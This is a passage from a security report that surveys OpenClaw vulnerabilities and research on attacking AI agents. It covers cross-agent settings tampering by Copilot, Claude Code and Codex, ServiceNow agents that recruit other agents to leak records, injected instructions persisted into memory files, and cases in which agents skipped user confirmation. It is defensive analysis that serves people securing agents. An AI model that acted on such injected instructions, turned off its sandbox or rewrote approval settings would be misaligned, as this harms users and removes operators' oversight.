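- Before version 2026.2.14, the bridge to the sandbox's browser accepted requests without a gateway login, and a caller could use it to run code in pages and copy cookies, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-28468* (2026).
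- Before version 2026.3.1, the browser controls stayed open if OpenClaw failed to set up authentication at startup, according to Vulners' *OpenClaw < 2026.3.1*.

The March audit reported another gap in authentication. Operators can turn off authentication at the gateway if a proxy handles it, but this setting also turned it off for the browser controls, which the proxy might not protect.

### The exposed remote desktop

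The sandbox's browser also has a remote desktop, through which a person can watch the agent and take over the mouse and keyboard. OpenClaw started the remote desktop without a password. Suwansathit and colleagues count this flaw among 17 sandbox advisories, not among the ten about browser tools.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe the desktop as open to any host that can reach it over the network. By default, however, OpenClaw made it available only on the gateway's own machine, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's andbox browser noVNC observer lacked VNC authentication* (2026), so other computers could reach it only if the operator had exposed the port more widely. The advisory they cite, GHSA-h9g4-589h-68xv, covers the unprotected browser bridge instead.

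OpenClaw version 2026.2.21 gave each container its own password and introduced short-lived links for viewing the desktop. Updating OpenClaw did not change containers that were already running, so operators also had to rebuild the browser image and recreate their containers.

The same release, 2026.2.21, contained a new flaw. Until version 2026.4.10, anyone who could reach a helper route for the remote desktop could obtain credentials for the browser session without logging in, according to OSV. The flaw probably came from the viewing links, which were new in that release.

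### Separate profiles and remote browsers

An agent can't misuse an account that its browser is not signed in to. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* describes three choices:

| Profile | Which browser the agent uses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw`, the default | A separate browser managed by OpenClaw | The operator must sign in again to any account the agent needs |
| `user` | The user's signed-in Chrome, through its debugging connection | Someone at the computer must accept Chrome's prompt the first time OpenClaw connects |
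| `chrome` | The user's signed-in Chrome, through an extension | The extension, but nobody at the computer |

OpenClaw recommends the extension when the agent needs existing logins and the user is away from the computer, for example when they are sending requests from a phone. The agent may then use the person's accounts while nobody is watching the screen. OpenClaw removed an earlier version of the extension connection in March 2026 and moved users to Chrome's own debugging connection, but the current documentation includes an extension again.

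A separate profile does not restrict which addresses the browser can visit. OpenClaw has another check to keep the agent's browser away from private networks and local services. Corgea's *OpenClaw's browser act interactions could bypass private-network navigation checks* reports that this check blocked an agent from opening a private address directly, but some actions on a page could still send the browser there. The agent could then read the private page.

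The gateway requires the `operator.admin` scope to relay browser control to a node. This makes sense because a personal laptop's browser may be signed in to accounts unrelated to the agent. But it means that an automation that only needs to operate a remote browser must also be given permission to change the gateway's configuration.

The rule has a gap if the operator enables Computer Control, which lets the gateway operate a node's desktop. According to OpenClaw, someone must enable this feature on the node and the gateway must approve it, but each action then requires only `operator.write`. With that permission, a caller can presumably use any browser open on the desktop. Operators who rely on the administrator requirement to protect a node's browser should leave Computer Control off.

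### OpenAI's Operator and misleading pages

An attacker may not need access to the browser's controls. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. They assumed that the attacker could write web pages or files for the agent to read but could not break into the platform. The agent worked in a session with the user's cookies and did not have to log in again for each task.

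In one attack, a page used a misleading overlay to make the agent click on something other than what it intended. The agent planned each click from a still image, so the page could also change between the screenshot and the click. In another attack, instructions hidden in content led the agent through ordinary-looking steps that ended with untrusted code running in its container. Jones and colleagues also got agents to skip asking the user for confirmation. They report similar behaviour in several other, unnamed agents.

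Most of the OpenClaw flaws above let an attacker connect to something that should have required a login, and OpenClaw could fix them by adding the missing check. The Operator attacks instead use a misleading page to prompt clicks from an agent that already has permission to use the browser. Origin checks and device keys do not help because the attacker never connects to the agent's controls, and the website receives the same valid cookie whether the user or the page prompted the click. An OpenClaw agent that reads web pages faces the same risk.

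The tests date from 2025, so newer models may resist these particular pages better. A separate browser profile limits the damage even when the model fails to resist a page, because the agent can only use the accounts signed in on that profile.

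## Agents that rewrote settings, their own and each other's

OpenClaw's main settings file determines which tools and plugins load, which commands need approval, whether tools run in a sandbox and how callers log in. Anyone who can change the file can turn these protections off without bypassing them, so OpenClaw treats that person as a trusted operator.

This rule is hard to apply to an agent. Operators may want an agent to adjust its own setup, for example by switching models, so it needs a way to change settings. But OpenClaw does not trust the model, because a prompt injection can direct it. An injected instruction that changes a setting can also do more lasting damage than one that runs a single command. The change remains after the conversation ends and the gateway restarts, and it can affect sessions that never contained the malicious text.

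### A guard with missing entries

In early 2026, an agent could change settings through OpenClaw's owner-only `gateway` tool, which had one method for changing part of the configuration and another for replacing all of it. According to OSV's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026), a model could use the first method to turn off exec approvals without the user's consent. Callers had once changed a node's approvals in a similar way, through the gateway's relay. The flaw in the `gateway` tool has a severity score of 8.2, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.28.

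The tool had a guard meant to stop a model from changing the operator's security settings, which refused changes to any setting on a protected list. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) reports that in versions before 2026.4.20, a model could still change the sandbox policy, enable plugins, alter the gateway's authentication and encryption, and add MCP servers. It could also loosen the limits on file access and on requests to private network addresses. An injected instruction could, for example, have turned off the sandbox so that the agent's later commands ran on the gateway's machine.

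OpenClaw extended the list and closed two ways around it. An operator can override a general setting for one agent, so the guard had to protect both the general setting and the override. It also had to detect a change to one entry in a list of values.

The extended list was still incomplete. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), published in May, the developers maintained the list by hand, and it had not kept up as the configuration grew. A model could still change settings that affected command execution, network proxies, credential forwarding and the operator's policy controls. OpenClaw had already replaced the list in version 2026.4.23, three days after the previous fix, judging by the version numbers.

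The two flaws are very similar but have different severity ratings. OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) scores the first at 6.0 (medium), as the advisory does, and OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026) scores the second at 7.7 (high). The advisory's 6.0 is based on the assumption that an attacker can change data but not read any. This score is probably too low, because a model that can turn off the sandbox or add an MCP server may then be able to read the gateway's stored credentials.

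Both attacks require a model with access to the owner's tool. The maintainers did not accept this as a reason to rate the second flaw lower. They reasoned that the model is not a trusted party even when it works for the owner, and that the guard was the boundary between the model and the owner. This is consistent with OpenClaw's rule that prompt injection alone does not count as a vulnerability.

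### Forbidden settings and permitted settings

Like the deny list on OpenClaw's tool-invocation route, the list of forbidden settings did not cover anything new by default. A developer who writes a new proxy feature has to remember the security list elsewhere in the code and decide whether the feature belongs on it. If the developer forgets, the software works normally and nobody notices the gap until a researcher or an attacker finds it.

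OpenClaw's replacement was a list of permitted settings. The agent could change a few prompt and model settings, and those that control whether it answers in a group chat only when someone mentions it. The tool refused every other change before sending anything to the gateway. If a developer forgot to add a harmless setting to the list, the agent would be unable to change it and a user would probably complain, but the omission would not create a vulnerability.

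Permitted settings can still be useful to an attacker. Changing a prompt setting could make an injected instruction permanent, and setting an agent to answer every message in a group exposes it to more text from strangers. Someone still has to judge each permitted setting, but there are far fewer of them than there are settings in the whole configuration.

The main drawback is that the agent cannot help with most setup tasks. For instance, a user who wants to connect a new chat channel has to do it some other way. This may be why OpenClaw has since moved to a different design.

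### Typed requests

In the current design, the `gateway` tool can read settings and start updates that the owner has requested, but it cannot change settings. An agent requests lasting changes from a built-in system agent through a separate tool, `openclaw`. The system agent can act only through typed operations, which are named actions with defined inputs, such as creating an agent, installing a plugin or changing the default model. The gateway's ordinary code checks the inputs and makes the change.

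One of these operations sets an individual configuration value, so typed operations alone do not stop the model from changing sensitive settings. Protection depends mostly on whether the requesting session has enough authority.

OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* sets out when a person has to approve such a request. The least restricted mode, Full Access, gives a session unrestricted file access and runs its commands without review. Only someone with `operator.admin` can select it. OpenClaw also infers Full Access for a session that has no explicit mode if its settings already allow unrestricted commands on the gateway's machine. The operator can change the approval rule, for the whole gateway or for one agent, with a setting called `autoApproveChanges`:

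| Session's authority | Setting left unset | Set to `true` | Set to `false` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access, selected or inferred | No human approval | No human approval | Human approval |
| Default settings that are restricted or that OpenClaw cannot assess | Human approval | No human approval | Human approval |

A fresh installation with default settings probably counts as Full Access. A prompt injection could make the agent change the settings, which it is permitted to do without human review. An approval step would add little protection, because an agent that can run any command on the gateway's machine could edit the settings file directly.

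The same argument does not apply to an operator who selects Full Access, or sets `autoApproveChanges` to `true`, but removes the agent's shell and file-editing tools. OpenClaw warns that the agent can still request changes that lead to code running on the host, such as installing a plugin. An operator who removed the shell as a precaution might not expect this. Setting `autoApproveChanges` to `false` restores human review.

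On a gateway with Full Access, the current rules let a model change far more than the April list of permitted settings did. They also appear looser than an intermediate version, found in an undated copy of OpenClaw's documentation, that required approval in the operator's interface for every change an agent requested.

OpenClaw makes an exception for changes to the approval rule itself. Turning on automatic approval, removing an explicit `false` or extending the permission to other agents requires direct action by an operator or human approval of that exact change. A model therefore cannot give itself permission to skip approval, but a person can carelessly grant it by approving a proposal that sets `autoApproveChanges` to `true`. Later changes then no longer need approval, even though the approval button is labelled "Allow once".

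### How a person approves a change

When an agent's request needs approval in OpenClaw, a person must press a button or type a specific command. A plain "yes" in the chat does not count. The approval covers only the exact proposal, and the request expires after ten minutes. OpenClaw checks the agent's authority again immediately before each lasting change, so an operator who withdraws permission can stop a change that is still being prepared.

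Someone who talks to the system agent directly can approve a proposal in ordinary words. OpenClaw matches clear answers against a fixed list and can send other replies to a separate model call that receives only the person's message and the proposal. The model that holds the conversation therefore does not decide whether the person agreed to its proposal.

Sessions that run on another company's agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, follow the same rules. But OpenClaw cannot yet verify all the restrictions those programs apply, so it asks a person about each change unless there is an explicit permission.

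### Other ways to reach the file

The gateway still has the write action that was removed from the agent's tool. According to OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)*, operators' programs can still use both original methods. An agent that has a shell and can read the gateway's token could presumably call them too.

Agents can also change settings through file tools. OpenClaw advises against giving an agent a broad workspace such as the user's whole home folder, because that folder contains the gateway's settings. Its documentation is inconsistent about where the tool that applies patches to files can write. According to the page on tool permissions, the tool is confined to the workspace by default, but according to the page on session modes, it can write outside the workspace by default. An operator who relies on this limit should set it explicitly.

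OpenClaw keeps a history of configuration changes, including manual edits to the file, even those made while the gateway was off. The history records which settings changed but not their values, to keep secrets out of the log. This can help an operator find an unwanted change. However, the history is in the same state directory as other gateway data, and an agent with an unrestricted shell could probably alter it too.

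### One coding agent changing another

Coding agents have a similar problem, but their settings are often in the project folder, next to the code they are meant to edit. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed that GitHub Copilot, AWS Kiro and several other agents could overwrite their own security settings after a prompt injection. Some vendors responded by requiring the user's permission for such changes.

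In September 2025, Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that this protection was too narrow. Copilot could no longer freely change its own settings, but it could still write to those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Many developers use two agents on the same project, for instance to have one review the other's code. In the demonstration, a prompt injection made Copilot add a malicious tool server to Claude Code's configuration. The next time the developer used Claude Code, it would start the server and could then loosen Copilot's settings.

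This attack requires only that the agents share a folder. They don't have to exchange messages or run at the same time. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, commented that sensibly designed agents had locked down their own settings, but that running several agents together made those settings vulnerable again.

Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft did not consider it severe enough to need an immediate security fix, though its team might look into better protections. A single vendor might understandably hesitate, because Copilot would have to recognise the settings of every other agent a developer might install. Developers also can't solve the problem by updating one product.

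### Kaplan's tests in 2026

Six months later, *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) showed that the attack still worked with a different pair of agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on Linux. Kaplan learned of Rehberger's earlier demonstration only after writing up the results.

Claude Code ran without a sandbox by default but asked permission for many actions. Codex asked less often but ran in a sandbox that let it write to the project and kept it from changing its own configuration folder.

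Both agents generally refused a direct request to weaken their own settings. They also refused when Kaplan put instructions for changing both agents' settings in one place, where either agent could see the whole plan. But when each agent saw only the instructions for changing the other's settings, both complied. Neither recognised that an ordinary-looking file in the project controlled another agent's security.

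Kaplan compares the attack to tampering with a startup script for PowerShell, the Windows command shell. Someone with few rights edits the script and waits for an administrator to open PowerShell, which then runs the script with the administrator's rights. Similarly, a sandboxed agent can change a file that a less restricted agent will load later. Codex's sandbox worked as designed, because the file Codex changed was inside the folder it was allowed to edit.

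Kaplan had told OpenAI that a slightly older version of Codex would weaken its own settings on request. By the time of the tests, Codex usually refused. Kaplan attributes these refusals to the model's judgement, which a cleverly worded prompt might get around. The account includes no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic about the cross-agent attack.

### Write-protected settings and separate accounts

The most direct remedy is to block agents from writing to any agent's settings, and to enforce this in software instead of relying on the model to refuse. Claude Code enforces permission rules in the program itself and protects certain paths, including the folder that holds its own settings. One mode skips permission prompts even for those paths, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. Protected paths help against cross-agent changes only if they include the other agents' folders,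 so if a vendor lists them by name, the list can become outdated, as OpenClaw's did.

Rehberger suggests a broader rule, that agents should at least ask before writing to any file or folder whose name starts with a dot. Many agents keep their settings in these files and folders, so the rule would cover products that a vendor has never heard of. But it would interrupt some legitimate work, because other development tools also use such names, and it would miss the instruction files with ordinary names that many agents read.

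Companies can also put important settings outside the project. Both Claude Code and Codex support managed settings, which an administrator installs for the whole system and a project's files cannot override. An administrator can use them to prohibit the modes that turn off approvals or the sandbox. As Kaplan points out, someone has to set this up correctly for every agent in use, and neither product is locked down this way by default.

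A vendor can also have its agent ignore risky settings when they come from a project. Anthropic does this for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. If a project's settings file selects that mode, Claude Code uses its built-in default instead. This protects users who have not configured anything, whether another agent or the project's author made the change.

Separate user accounts can protect each agent's settings through the operating system's file permissions. If OpenClaw and a coding agent run under different accounts, the coding agent normally cannot edit the settings in OpenClaw's home folder. This works less well for two coding agents on one project, because both need to write to the shared folder. Making the settings file read-only may not be enough, since on Linux an account that can write to a folder can usually replace the files in it. The settings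 have to be stored where neither agent can write.

### Approving a file again after it changes

An agent could instead allow project files to change and ask the user to review the changes. Codex does this for hooks, commands that an agent runs automatically at certain points, such as the start of a session. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), Codex began storing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each hook's definition in version 0.129.0. If the definition changes, Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it. Hooks that an administrator installed through managed settings are exempt.

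This would catch a new hook that another agent had planted in the project, but not a change to a script that an approved hook runs, because the fingerprint covers only the hook's definition. OpenClaw also ties its exec approvals to the script file when it can identify one.

Renewed approval also depends on whether the user understands what has changed. A short hook may be easy to judge, but a developer who sees the same prompt after every update may start to accept it without reading it. Renewed approval probably works best for settings that rarely change and have a large effect, such as those that start programs automatically.

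### What a trusted project can run

Both Codex and Claude Code ask whether the user trusts a project before loading its settings. Datadog Security Labs tested what could run after the user agreed but before they typed anything.

In Codex, a project's configuration could define a local MCP server, which Codex started as soon as the project opened, even if the model never used it. Codex did not apply the second review that it requires for hooks. In Claude Code, a project could supply environment settings that affected how Claude Code found other programs. When it collected information from Git at startup, it ran a program from the project instead of the real Git. Neither test required a response from the model or approval of a shell command.

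These were controlled tests, but attackers already use the same approach. Datadog Security Labs cites three malicious software packages that added startup hooks for Claude Code. The hooks ran each time a developer reopened an affected project. It also cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects as part of a job interview. In that case, the code editor Visual Studio Code ran the attackers' task.

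With a trust prompt, the user must judge a whole project in one decision, often before reading it. Datadog Security Labs provides a search that finds many common settings that can start programs, but it warns that an empty result does not prove a project safe. Blocking known environment settings would not be enough either, because any program can define a new one that causes code to run.

The prompt also comes too early to stop the attacks that Rehberger and Kaplan describe. The project may be safe when the developer trusts it, but an agent changes it afterward. In Codex, the renewed review might catch a planted hook but would miss a planted MCP server.

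Datadog Security Labs recommends treating a decision to trust a project like a decision to run its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without valuable credentials. Datadog sells products that monitor for this kind of attack, but the advice does not require them. A disposable environment also limits the effects of one agent changing another's settings, if both agents stay inside it. But a developer who later opens the same folder with an agent on their own computer would load whatever settings the first agent left there.

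## Messages and delegated runs between agents

Agents can also influence each other without sharing a folder, when one sends another a message or delegates part of a task to it. In OpenClaw, an agent can send a message to another session with `sessions_send` and start a subagent in a new session with `sessions_spawn`. Suwansathit and colleagues place only one of their 470 advisories under communication between agents. They attribute the low number to how new this kind of attack is, not to a lack of risk.

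### A message stored as the user's words

Each part of the text that an agent platform sends to a model has a role. The system role is for the developer's instructions, the user role for the person's requests and the tool role for the output of tools. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* that providers train their models to give priority to the higher roles when instructions conflict.

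Before version 2026.2.13, OpenClaw stored messages from other sessions under the user role and kept no record of where they came from. If an agent that reads incoming email followed an injected instruction and passed it on to the operator's main session, the instruction would look exactly like something the operator had typed. GitHub's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026), the advisory for this flaw (GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645), rates its severity as high and compares it to a confused deputy.

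OpenClaw now records each message's origin, which can be an external user, another session or an internal part of the system. The code that reads transcripts and saves memories checks this record, so it no longer treats another agent's message as the user's. OpenClaw also adds a visible marker to the message when it rebuilds the prompt. The message still has the user role, because OpenClaw has to stay compatible with the model providers' interfaces.

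### What a label achieves

Ordinary code can rely on the label. For example, a program that saves the user's preferences can skip every message that came from another session. The model also sees the label, and according to OpenClaw's *Session tools*, the receiving agent "should" treat such a message as data from a tool and not as an instruction from the user. But the label doesn't prevent the model from following the message, and the message's user role may make that more likely.

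A label is still better than none, because a model can't treat a message with more caution if it looks identical to the operator's. But the tests that came with the fix cover how OpenClaw stores and processes the label, not how often models take it into account.

An agent with a shell might also send a message without the label by using the operator's command-line program. The program now rejects such messages if it detects that an agent's shell started it. OpenClaw describes this check as a way to prevent accidents, not as authentication.

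Claude Code also labels messages between a user's sessions, but adds checks in the program itself. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, a message from another session cannot answer a permission prompt, and Claude Code does not execute commands such as `/compact` that appear in the message. If the message asks for something that needs permission, the user sees the usual prompt. The rule against changing settings at another session's request is weaker because it is only an instruction to the model.

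A Claude Code session that skips permission prompts can act on a message without asking the user. By default, Claude Code therefore holds messages to such a session until the user approves them, unless the sender identifies itself as another session that skips prompts. This exception relies on the sender's self-identification, but other users' sessions on a shared machine cannot deliver messages.

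OpenClaw has a similar control, but it is off by default. Each session has separate preferences for sending and receiving messages. Each can be set to Always, Ask or Never, and starts at Always. Under Ask, a person must approve a new message before it can start any work. Only the session's creator or an administrator can change these preferences, and agents cannot do so through their session tools.

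### Which sessions an agent can reach

A setting called `tools.sessions.visibility` determines which sessions an agent's tools can list, read, search and message. It has four levels:

- `self` covers only the current session.
- `tree` adds the sessions that the current one started. The main session can also reach every other session of the same agent.
- `agent` covers all of the agent's sessions, which may include conversations with different people.
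- `all`, the default, covers every session on the gateway.

Messaging between different agents is also on by default. An unsandboxed agent can therefore read other people's conversations with other agents, and the history tool returns any passwords or keys in them unmasked. The history tool leaves out tool results unless the agent requests them. Sessions marked incognito stay hidden from all these tools.

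A sandboxed session can reach only the sessions it started, even if the general setting is `all`. Unsandboxed agents can still read the sandboxed session's transcript.

In February 2026, OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) recorded a medium-severity flaw in which session tools could reach more sessions than some operators intended. An April copy of OpenClaw's *Session Tools* gave a narrower default than the current one, `tree`. OpenClaw now rejects reports that treat the wider default as a vulnerability in itself, because everyone on a gateway is supposed to trust each other. Its security audit reports the default as information and warns only if it finds signs that people with different levels of trust share the gateway.

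### How an operator narrows access

OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes several ways to restrict these tools:

| Setting | Effect | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| `tools.sessions.visibility` set to `agent`, `tree` or `self` | Limits which sessions an agent can read and message | Under `agent`, reading other people's conversations with the same agent |
| `tools.agentToAgent.enabled` set to `false` | Blocks ordinary access between agents | Reaching one's own subagents, under `tree` or `all` |
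| `tools.agentToAgent.allow` | Permits access only between the listed agents | Access in both directions between any two listed agents |
| An agent's own `send` list | Limits which other agents it can message | Reading their sessions, unless visibility is also narrower |

An empty `send` list blocks an agent from messaging any other agent, but an empty `allow` list permits every agent. An operator who empties the `allow` list to shut off access would therefore leave it open.

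Keeping each person's direct messages in a separate session doesn't restrict access either. It stops one person's messages from appearing in another's conversation history, but an agent can still open both histories with its session tools.

With narrow visibility, a `send` list lets one agent ask another for help without access to its history. In OpenClaw's example, a specialist agent can send a request to an operations agent and receive the reply, but cannot read the operations agent's other conversations. The gateway checks the list again just before it accepts the message. If the operator later removes the permission, messages already accepted still go through.

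For an agent that handles untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends removing the tools for sending messages and starting subagents. This is the simplest choice for an agent that only answers questions from the public.

### What a delegated run inherits

When an agent starts a subagent, the new run keeps the authority and model restrictions of the person who made the original request, along with any sandbox requirement. Unless the operator allows otherwise, an agent can start subagents only under its own name, so it cannot choose a different agent with better tools.

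The child normally starts with an empty conversation. The parent can instead give the child a copy of its own transcript. This may be useful for a long task, but it also passes on any private information or injected text in the transcript.

If a parent sets the `sandbox` option to `require`, the run fails to start unless the child's environment is a sandbox. The default, `inherit`, doesn't impose this requirement. An operator's unsandboxed agent might use `require` when it delegates reading an unfamiliar website, so that the child cannot run commands on the gateway's machine.

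But the model sets this option each time it calls the tool, so a parent that is already following an injected instruction could leave it out. A sandbox required by a person's role is more dependable because the gateway applies it whatever options the model sets.

In February, OpenClaw did not let a subagent start another one and withheld session tools from subagents by default. It now allows delegation up to five levels deep by default, and operators can set a lower limit.

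A child agent can also inherit information it should not have. GitLab's *Sandboxed session spawn could expose the real workspace path to child prompts* (2026) describes a flaw that could reveal the workspace's location on the host to the child of a sandboxed parent. The path alone does not give access to the files, but it could help an attacker who finds another flaw.

Results must also return to the parent with the right authority. When a node's output triggered a run, OpenClaw previously gave that run the rights of the session that received the output. Under the current rules, a run that continues after a command or subagent finishes keeps the authority of the person who started the work, so a guest's result arriving in the owner's session does not give the run the owner's rights.

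When the owner starts the work, the parent agent can still use some owner-only plugin tools after the child agent reports back. OpenClaw does not treat the child's text as a user instruction, but the parent's model reads it while those tools are available. A prompt injection that the child picked up from a website could therefore cause the parent to misuse them. The permission ends when the user sends a new message, the owner loses that status or the gateway restarts.

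### When a role changes during the work

An administrator may reduce someone's permissions while that person's agents are still working. If OpenClaw checked permissions only at the start, a queued message or subagent could continue with rights the person no longer had.

For restrictions on models, OpenClaw applies both the old and the new limits to work it has already accepted. If $M_0$ is the set of models that the person could use when OpenClaw accepted the work, and $M_t$ is the set permitted now, the work can use only

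$$M_0 \cap M_t$$

Suppose a person starts a task while allowed to use models A and B, and an administrator then changes that person's role to allow B and C. The task and its subagents can continue to use B. They lose access to A immediately, and OpenClaw cancels any request to A that is still running. They cannot use C, although the person can use it for a new task.

Scopes follow a stricter rule. If an administrator changes the scopes that the gateway's configuration grants to a named person, OpenClaw revokes the authority of work that person has already delegated. Restoring the scopes does not restore that authority, so the person must make a new request. This prevents an old queued message from becoming active again weeks later because someone regained a permission for another reason.

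As an exception, a person's request running in Codex may continue under the receiver's authority after the sender loses access if Codex has combined it with other work and OpenClaw's hooks for tracking it are unavailable. This applies only to work that started without a model restriction.

### A guest asks a stronger agent to act

Suppose a team's gateway has two agents. The help-desk agent answers guests, whose role limits them to that agent and requires a sandbox. The operations agent runs outside a sandbox and can execute commands on the gateway's machine. A guest asks the help-desk agent to have the operations agent read a private log file.

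By default, the help-desk agent cannot send the message because its sandboxed session can reach only the sessions it started. It also cannot start a subagent under the operations agent's name.

Even if the operator loosens both limits so that the agents can work together, the request should still fail, because the gateway treats it as coming from the guest. The guest's role does not include the operations agent, and a person who must use a sandbox cannot start a run in a session that executes on the host.

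These role checks are available only if the operator has set up named roles. Without them, the operator might run the help-desk agent outside a sandbox, remove its shell and let it message the operations agent. The operations agent would then receive a labelled request and could read the log with its own tools. OpenClaw warns that permission to send messages "is not isolation from a privileged target's behavior". Setting the operations session to Ask would put a person between the two agents. An operator who does not trust the guests at all needs a separate gateway.

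When several people share a session, the agent can specify whose authority a session tool should use. OpenClaw accepts only verified participants and checks their current access. However, according to OpenClaw, selecting a person does not mean that the person requested or approved the action. If a guest and a maintainer share a session, an injected instruction could presumably make the agent select the maintainer.

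The guest's text can also reach the operations agent without a message. By default, that agent can read the guest's transcript despite the sandbox. If a maintainer asks it to summarise the day's guest conversations, it may find and follow an instruction in them. Because the maintainer made the request, none of the guest's limits apply.

### ServiceNow agents that recruited others

The security company AppOmni demonstrated this kind of attack on Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's software for managing company records and support requests (The Hacker News, November 2025).

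Now Assist agents can find other agents to help with a task they cannot complete alone. AppOmni identified three conditions for this, all of which the default configuration met. The chosen language model had to support the feature, the agents had to belong to the same team, and each agent had to be discoverable by others. Agents published to the same chat assistant joined one team automatically, often without administrators realising it.

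In the test, an attacker with few rights, who could not read other people's tickets, created a support ticket containing hidden instructions for agents. An administrator later asked an agent to categorise the ticket, and that agent recruited a second one that could read and change records. Together they copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

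AppOmni used other prompts to get agents to give a user the administrator role and to send records out by email. The agents ran with the rights of the person who started the conversation, in this case an administrator, not those of the person who wrote the ticket.

The attack relied on the second agent's tools and ran with the administrator's rights. Passing the requester's identity from one agent to the next, as OpenClaw does, would not have stopped it, because the administrator had made the request and the platform treated the attacker's text as part of the material to read.

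ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. That is a fair description of the individual features, since agents are supposed to cooperate and act for the person using them. It is a less convincing defence of the defaults, because a company that publishes a harmless agent for sorting tickets would not expect that it could recruit one that assigns administrator roles.

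AppOmni recommends placing agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person to supervise tools that change records or send email. Companies can make both changes without the monitoring product that AppOmni also promotes. A separate setting, off by default in 2025, can make supervised tools run automatically.

### When tool output becomes an instruction

An injected instruction in a tool's output normally has a low-authority role and disappears when the session ends. Li and colleagues studied what they call context privilege escalation, in which the instruction moves somewhere it has more authority or lasts longer. For instance, tool output from a website might lead an agent to write the instruction into a memory file. The next time the agent starts, the platform loads that file with a higher-authority role, and the model's context no longer shows that the text came from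 a website.

OpenClaw labels a message that came from another session, but the label is probably lost if the receiving agent copies the text into a memory file.

Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125275 Trust Boundary Violation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that OpenClaw treated output from background commands as trusted system events, so a local user could insert instructions into an agent's later turns without using a memory file.

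Li and colleagues describe each source of text as $S = (s, \rho, \sigma)$, where $s$ is the content, $\rho$ its role and $\sigma$ its scope, meaning how widely the platform loads it. Here, scope does not mean a permission such as `operator.read`. It can cover one session, one project or all of a user's projects. If an attacker's content moves from source $S_j$ to source $S_k$, there are two kinds of escalation:

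$$\rho_j < \rho_k \quad \text{(a higher role)} \qquad\qquad \sigma_j < \sigma_k \quad \text{(a wider scope)}$$

Both can happen at once, as when a tool's output ends up in a memory file that the agent loads for every project.

The researchers built a tool called CORA to search for such paths in 12 agent programs. A language model read each program's source code and listed the places the program loaded text from. CORA then put random values in those places, ran the program and checked which values reached the program's model and in what role. It confirmed 282 sources, and text from 183 of them entered the system role, the highest role. OpenClaw had the most, with 41 sources, 33 of them in the system role.

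CORA then paired each source with others that had a higher role or wider scope, which gave 1,761 possible paths. It tested each path in two runs. In the first, the weaker source contained a request for the agent to copy an instruction into the stronger one. For the second, CORA removed the original instruction and restarted the agent with an unrelated task. CORA recorded whether the copied instruction reached the model and whether the agent followed it, for example by running a harmless script.

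With GPT-5.5 as the model, the copied instruction reached the stronger source on 1,315 paths, about three-quarters of the total, and the agent followed it on 1,034. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini produced nearly the same totals, 1,284 and 1,028. The results with GPT-5.5 varied between programs:

| Program | Possible paths | Instruction loaded | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 468 | 225 (48%) | 222 (47%) |
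| OpenCode | 246 | 197 (80%) | 148 (60%) |
| Goose | 244 | 236 (97%) | 173 (71%) |
| Hermes Agent | 171 | 149 (87%) | 90 (53%) |
| Codex | 127 | 92 (72%) | 80 (63%) |
| Cline | 103 | 94 (91%) | 80 (78%) |
| Gemini CLI | 102 | 102 (100%) | 65 (64%) |
| Kimi CLI | 74 | 39 (53%) | 34 (46%) |
| Aider | 62 | 42 (68%) | 24 (39%) |
| Pi-mono | 58 | 39 (67%) | 38 (66%) |
| Qwen Code | 55 | 55 (100%) | 42 (76%) |
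| Claude Code | 51 | 45 (88%) | 38 (75%) |

Claude Code did somewhat better with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which followed the instruction on 31 of the 51 paths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it on 40.

These percentages apply only after an attacker has placed text in the weaker source, so they are not the chance that a real attack succeeds. Some of those sources are project files that outsiders may be unable to change. Li and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because CORA used a simple template and a human attacker could write better instructions. But a model has less reason to refuse a harmless script than a request to steal files, and newer models may respond differently.

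The programs' choice of roles is easier to change than the models' behaviour. Codex and Claude Code, for example, load a project's memory files under the user role, while OpenClaw and several others use the system role. A lower role would not stop an agent from copying the text but would give the copied instruction less authority.

Li and colleagues reported their findings to all 12 projects. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released versions with mitigations. The researchers also want each vendor to publish a list of everything its agent loads, with the role and scope of each source. Operators could then see which files to protect from the agent's own writing tools.

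## NVIDIA OpenShell: deciding policy outside the sandbox

An OpenClaw gateway runs the agent, loads its plugins, stores its credentials and decides what each caller may do, all in one process, so a fault in one of these jobs can expose the others. OpenClaw can use NVIDIA's OpenShell as a sandbox for its tools, but OpenShell can also contain an entire agent platform. The agent and its plugins then run inside the sandbox, while the credentials and the decisions about network access stay outside.

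NVIDIA (2026) gives the reason for this design: "An agent cannot govern itself." OpenShell treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted for as long as it runs. The software is fairly new. NVIDIA first offered it as an early preview, then contributed it in November 2026 to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation (Barkley, 2026, *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*).

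### The gateway, supervisor, broker and driver

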